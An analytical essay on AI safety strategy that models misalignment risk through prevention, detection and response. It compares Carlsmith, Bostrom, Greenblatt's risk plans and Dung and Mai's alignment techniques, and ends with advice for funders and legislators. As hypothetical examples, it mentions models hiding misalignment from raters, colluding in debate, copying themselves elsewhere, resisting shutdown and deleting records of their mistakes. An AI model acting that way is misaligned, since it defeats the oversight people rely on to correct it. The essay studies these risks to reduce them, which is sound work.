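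Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, divides the problem in a similar way. He imagines explorers in a dark cave where toxic slime releases poison gas if anyone touches it. A heat lamp melts the slime safely, a flashlight shows where it is, and restraint means waiting until the way is clear. In the model, the lamp lowers m, the flashlight raises d, and restraint raises r. Raising d does little when r is low, because explorers who see the slime may walk on anyway.

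### Strengthening the weaker link

A small gain in detection reduces the risk by mr times the size of the gain. The same gain in response reduces it by md times its size. Each is worth more when the other is already high, so effort does most good on whichever is weaker. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Open scenario | Hidden scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing the misalignment (d) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
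| Chance of an effective response (r) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Remaining risk | 0.82m | 0.82m |
| Risk removed by five points more detection | 0.01m | 0.045m |
| Risk removed by five points more response | 0.045m | 0.01m |

In the open scenario, people see the misalignment 90% of the time (d = 0.9) but deal with only 20% of the cases they see (r = 0.2). Raising r to 0.25 therefore removes 4.5 times as much risk as raising d to 0.95. In the hidden scenario, the same increase of 0.05 removes 4.5 times as much risk when applied to d as when applied to r.

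A person who doesn't know which column is right can give the open scenario a weight w between 0 and 1. The expected benefits of a five-point improvement are then:

response: 0.05m × (0.2 + 0.7w)

detection: 0.05m × (0.9 − 0.7w)

These are equal when w is 0.5. If a point of response takes twice as much effort as a point of detection, response is the better use of effort only when w is above 0.76. If it takes more than 4.5 times as much, detection is better even for someone certain of the open scenario.

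The record of 2026 is a poor guide to w because it includes only misbehaviour that people noticed. A long list of such incidents is compatible with any amount of concealment. The weight probably also changes over time. As models become harder to monitor, a developer that today mainly lacks the will to stop could in a few years mainly lack knowledge of the misbehaviour.

Other researchers have reached the model's main conclusion through different reasoning. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* argues that research that reveals scheming is less valuable, though still useful, if developers would deploy a known schemer anyway.

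*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models safety testing in much more detail. In its model, a new system's true risk is unknown and could start anywhere from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, and riskier systems fail these tests more often. The best policy is to launch soon after repeated passes and wait after failures, which does better than any launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to let the results guide them. A perfect test therefore removes no risk if r is zero.

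### How detection and response affect each other

The table covers worlds in which one link is weak and the other strong, but both could be weak. If d and r are both 0.2, the risk is 0.96m. Raising either one to 0.9 reduces it only to 0.82m, while raising both reduces it to 0.19m. In such a world, funding only detection could produce major technical progress but reduce the risk only slightly until someone else fixes the response.

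The formula also treats d and r as independent, but a change in one can change the other. Clearer evidence can make people more willing to act, which makes detection more valuable than the table suggests. Poor repairs can make detection harder by hiding a fault without fixing it. Anthropic's plan of repeated audits carries this risk if the company reuses the same few tests.

Suppose people see a fault 90% of the time, and a patch cures it 20% of the time. If a fault that survives the first patch is just as easy to see, two rounds of patching cure it in about 31% of cases. If the failed patch lowers the chance of seeing it to 50%, two rounds cure it in about 25%. The effect on what the developer believes is larger. The share of cases in which the open scenario becomes a hidden one, because the fault survives the patch and nobody can see any further sign of it, rises from 7% to 36%.

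Needless stops are missing from the formula altogether. Let f be the chance that a harmless system sets off an alarm, and let c be the cost of a needless stop as a fraction of the cost of a disaster. If people are as ready to act on a false alarm as on a real one, the total expected loss is:

m(1 − dr) + (1 − m)frc

Making people more willing to stop then helps only if md is greater than (1 − m)fc. With m at 10%, d at 0.9 and f at 0.1, it helps as long as a needless stop does less harm than the disaster. With worse tests (d at 0.2 and f at 0.3), it stops helping once a needless stop does more than about 7% as much harm as the disaster. A two-week pause in training does far less harm than that compared with an AI takeover, so this is a weak objection to short stops, though it matters more for pauses that last many years.

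Bostrom makes the case against long pauses by counting the people who would die while waiting for medicine that superintelligent AI might provide. In his simplest example, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching immediately gives them a longer expected life if:

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. When he adds the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, in many versions of his model the best course is to move quickly to very capable systems and then pause briefly before full deployment. He counts only the interests of people now alive, so he leaves out the loss of all future generations, which many others consider the main reason for caution.

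*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay in Carlsmith's series, gives future generations much more weight. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worth it as long as it reduces the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

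Response measures are needed even on Bostrom's calculation, because somebody must be able to impose the brief pause he favours. In both calculations, the value of a stop depends on the research people do during it, because a stop in which nobody learns anything only postpones the same risk.

### Preventing misalignment

Work that lowers m is valuable in either scenario. The remaining risk is 0.82m in both columns of the table, so making dangerous misalignment 5% less likely removes 0.041m. In each scenario, that is nearly as much as the better five-point improvement removes and four times as much as the worse one does. If all three improvements cost the same, prevention is the best choice for any w between about 0.11 and 0.89.

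Nobody knows whether similar improvements in prevention, detection and response take the same effort. Making misalignment 5% rarer may be far harder than raising detection or response by five percentage points. It is also hard to tell whether misalignment has become rarer, because developers judge prevention by looking for misalignment and may have missed it. Prevention work therefore needs some detection to guide it.

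The kind of prevention that works also depends on the scenario. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail. One condition is that models become strongly deceptive early in training, which resembles the hidden scenario. Another is that developers won't accept the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe. This resembles the open scenario, since a developer can know that a safer method exists and still reject it.

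Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots, makes products both more useful and better behaved, so developers already fund it. But a deceptive model could undermine it by behaving well for the raters. "Scientist AI", a proposed system, would explain and predict things without pursuing goals, so Dung and Mai expect it to avoid deception. They also expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it. Publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop it because they face less commercial pressure.

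Two other techniques complement each other better because they fail under different conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's falsehoods. This could uncover a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It takes few resources and doesn't depend on debaters, but it might fail on a model that became deceptive early. In theory, the two together cover almost every condition on the list.

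Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they know of no leading model trained through debate. Every technique they examine except Scientist AI also fails if a model generalises wrongly from its alignment training, and so behaves well in situations like those it trained on but badly elsewhere. Better understanding of how models generalise would therefore support nearly every method of prevention, which makes it a good research topic for someone unsure about w.

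### Plans for different amounts of political will

The model treats r as a number that people can raise a few points at a time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, instead starts from how much political will the world has and asks what people could do with it. There are five plans, including Plan E, his name for a near-total absence of effort.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they can do |
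|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, in strong cooperation | Spend about ten years on safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | Secure one to three years of lead time for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Use its own lead of two to nine months, then hand further work to AI systems quickly |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Use limited computing power to reduce risk and make the handover plausibly safe |
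| E | Almost nobody | Try to create more political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, though these are one researcher's judgements. If m were 80% in both worlds, dr would have to be about 0.06 under Plan E and 0.91 under Plan A. To reach 0.91, people would have to, for example, see about 95% of dangerous misalignment and respond effectively to about 95% of what they see. More plausibly, part of the gap comes from a lower m under Plan A. The main benefit of Plan A's ten extra years may be that researchers use them to build systems that are less likely to be misaligned.

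Plan A has the lowest risk, but Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into C and D because he considers how likely each world is as well as how dangerous it is. Moving one percentage point of probability from E to A would reduce the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. If a world like Plan D had a 40% chance, researchers could achieve the same reduction by making takeover in that world 1.7 percentage points less likely. For a few people already working inside a company, that may be much easier than helping to bring about an international agreement.

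Supporters of a slowdown want something close to Greenblatt's Plan A, and the AI Futures Project gave its scenario the same name. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the project, who wants AI development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

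Since October 2025, leading developers have called for a slower pace, which makes more ambitious plans seem less unlikely. But Plan C requires a company to have months to spare, and a company whose rivals are only weeks behind would need a government or an agreement with its competitors to get that time.

Nobody knows which scenario will occur, so there is a good case for having plans that could work if others fail. A plan with eight necessary steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, has only a 43% chance of working. Two such plans give a 68% chance that at least one works, if they fail for unrelated reasons. A backup that relies on the same assumptions as the first plan adds much less.

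Technical safety measures can use different methods and still all depend on the developer's willingness to use them. Shah and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from advanced AI, which focuses on technical ways of preventing misuse and misalignment. Its first line of defence against misalignment is to keep a model from pursuing misaligned goals, and its second is to limit the harm if the model does so anyway. The second can back up the first if the first fails for technical reasons, but neither works if the company decides that safety is too expensive. A law or an outside veto would cover that failure, while better interpretability would cover cases where a regulator cannot see what is wrong.

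Carlsmith also warns against planning only for the worst case. Someone who insists on provable safety may neglect ordinary precautions that would work in easier cases. He is equally critical of strategies that offer nothing if alignment turns out to be hard. Both warnings are reasons to put most effort into the cases where it is likely to make a difference, while keeping some plan for the hardest ones.

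### Evidence that decision-makers can check

Some research can improve both detection and response. A finding that only a few specialists understand may help someone see a danger without making anyone more likely to stop it. If a board member, a minister and a rival's engineers can all understand and check the finding, it reaches more of the people with power, and they have fewer reasons to dismiss it.

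*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* argues for this kind of work. It calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to allow deployment while such a problem remains unsolved. If so, solving a legible problem may do little good or even harm, because it removes a reason to delay deployment while less obvious problems remain. Making an obscure problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

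In the model, this depends heavily on the leaders. If nobody would otherwise notice a problem, making everyone see it reduces the risk from m to m(1 − r). That removes 90% of the risk if r is 0.9, so "almost as good" is fair, but only 20% if r is 0.2. In the open scenario, leaders deploy systems whose problems they already understand, so solving those problems is still valuable.

The essay also mentions Paul Christiano's objection that researchers may need to solve legible problems in today's models to gain the knowledge and skill for harder ones. That seems right for some work, such as learning how to repair a model without teaching it to hide its faults. The objection is a weaker defence of work that mainly makes a product easier to sell.

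Evidence can be alarming without being persuasive. Suppose researchers find a model deleting records of its mistakes. A minister would learn very little from a score on the company's private misalignment index. A stronger report would include the records before and after the deletion, and compare the model's behaviour when only its incentive to delete them changes. The researchers would also test the harmless explanation that the model was clearing disk space, predict in writing how often the behaviour will recur in the next 1,000 runs, and give an outside evaluator what it needs to repeat the experiment. A competitor that can run the same test on its own model has less reason to suspect exaggeration.

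If such a project raised both d and r by three points, it would remove about 0.034m in either scenario. A specialised project that raised only one of them by five points would remove 0.045m in the scenario it suited and 0.01m in the other. If both projects cost the same, the shared evidence is the better choice for any w between about 0.32 and 0.68. The gains are invented, but the example shows why evidence that outsiders can check is attractive when people disagree about which scenario is likelier.

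Evidence designed to persuade can also mislead. Researchers who want a dramatic result may choose an artificial test and underplay its limits. If critics expose the exaggeration, decision-makers may distrust the next warning, which would lower r. The essay on restraint warns that poorly judged efforts to slow AI could cause backlash or polarisation without making anyone safer. Researchers should therefore publish failed predictions and harmless explanations that testing has not ruled out, even when these weaken the case for a stop.

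Catching failures early could also leave the public without a warning shot strong enough to change policy. But letting an AI system cause serious harm in the hope of a better political response would be reckless, since nobody can guarantee that the harm will stay limited or that people will respond well. Disclosing a failed attempt gives the public some of the same information with much less harm. The disclosure will usually be less vivid than an accident, so it needs records and independent checks that make it hard to explain away.

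### Other measures that help in both scenarios

Several measures could survive a wrong guess about w:

| Measure | If the system conceals its misalignment | If people see it and carry on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere | Prevents others from stealing and running a model that its developer has halted | Does not restrain the developer |
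| Alternative training methods kept ready | Offer a method less prone to deception | Make it less costly to abandon a faulty model | Developers must pay before they know they need them |
| Shared research findings | Let more people look for dangers | Let rivals and governments learn what to avoid | Can reveal trade secrets or speed up rivals |
| Embedded evaluators free to publish | Add people who look for different faults | Carry a warning outside the company | Cannot order a stop |
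| Activity records nobody can alter | Help investigators reconstruct what the model did | Show who knew about a danger and when | Someone must search them |

*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* already listed information security as a priority, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and AI projects that are both successful and careful. It argued that people working on existential risk were giving security and standards too little attention at the time. It also acknowledged that many of its readers thought the careful projects would do more harm than good. Such a project could show that safety is practical and give cautious people influence, but it could also intensify the race. The other three kinds of work are safer recommendations because they are useful whoever is leading.

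Dung and Mai argue for keeping alternative training methods in reserve. If models trained in the usual way began to resist shutdown, developers would benefit from already having a way to train systems that don't. Having one would also make it easier to act on evidence of misalignment, because a company would lose some months of work by switching methods but may have to give up its main product if it has no alternative.

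Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a similar double benefit of openness in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". But sharing every finding could also help less careful developers build capable systems sooner. A narrower rule might require developers to tell one another and regulators which training methods produced dangerous behaviour, while letting them withhold details that would only help a competitor.

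### Advice for a researcher, a funder and a legislator

A technical researcher should start by asking who would act on a successful result. If a company already has people who would halt a model on good evidence, better detection could be enough to prevent a disaster. If its leaders have accepted similar evidence before and continued anyway, the researcher could do more by preventing the misalignment, finding a cheaper repair, or producing evidence for people outside the company. Anyone working in a company with little interest in safety is roughly in the Plan D scenario, where a small, practical improvement may be worth more than a design the company will never pay for.

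The split should also depend on researchers' skills. Given the numbers in the table, an interpretability researcher who could raise detection by five points for every point they could add to response should stay in interpretability, even if they are certain of being in the open scenario. The essay on restraint supports serious political work but rejects the view that safety researchers should abandon technical research for it.

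Researchers should put more effort into detection if investigators discover a dangerous aim in an old model after earlier audits missed it, especially if they discover it by accident. If leaders understood the finding, agreed that it was serious and released the next model anyway, giving them better detection would be less useful. If developers stop promptly but cannot find a lasting fix, diagnosis and prevention deserve more effort than further detection.

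A funder has to compare projects by what its money adds. Developers have commercial reasons to build monitoring tools, and OpenAI already spends heavily on them. They have much less reason to pay for laws, outside vetoes or organisations that might stop them. If companies would have produced four of the five points of detection without a grant, the grant adds only one. An independent funder should give response a larger share than it would based on w alone, and choose detection projects that companies have reasons to avoid, such as audits whose results they cannot suppress.

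Another reason to favor policy work is that human effort may become scarcer there than in technical safety research. AI systems can increasingly do the technical research, while slowing AI is, according to the essay on restraint, an especially political problem that depends on the decisions of people and institutions. This argument is weaker if nobody can trust the AI systems' safety research, since people would then have to check much of it themselves.

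The funder has reason to support work on both scenarios, even if one looks like a slightly better investment, because the best projects for each run out and work on each makes work on the other more useful. A reasonable starting portfolio would include prevention, evidence that outsiders can check, and some specialised work on both detection and response. The funder could then adjust new grants as evidence arrives.

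A single event can justify a large change in w. Suppose a funder starts with w at 0.5, and a developer then keeps a dangerous product on sale after accepting clear evidence against it. If the funder thinks this had a 60% chance in the open scenario and a 10% chance in the hidden one, w rises to 0.86. That is above 0.76, so response becomes the better choice even at twice the price. An ordinary two-week pause, which both camps expect, should change w very little.

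Legislators don't need to settle w before acting. They can require reports of unauthorised access, records that developers cannot alter, protection for employees who raise concerns, and access for independent evaluators. They can also let a regulator impose a short halt after a clearly defined event. This preparation, which the essay on restraint calls "building the brakes", makes a stop possible without deciding beforehand that one will be necessary.

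The same essay describes several ways that brakes could do harm. An international system strong enough to halt AI development could concentrate power in a few hands, and a badly designed halt could let authoritarian governments catch up. A law should therefore specify how development may resume as well as how it stops. The standard for resuming should be demanding but possible to meet, and officials should have to weigh what another month of delay would achieve. Because poor tests make needless stops more likely, a legislature that creates a power to halt should also fund the regulator to develop better tests.

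If several halts uncovered no danger, legislators should narrow the trigger or improve the tests before they extend the power to halt. If developers began to withdraw profitable products on good evidence without being ordered to, legal compulsion would be less urgent, though a law might still be needed for the least careful company. If a serious fault was discovered years after a model's release, and no employee had known of it, a stronger power to halt would not have helped. The better reform would be to keep records longer and hold regular outside audits, including audits of models that nobody suspects.
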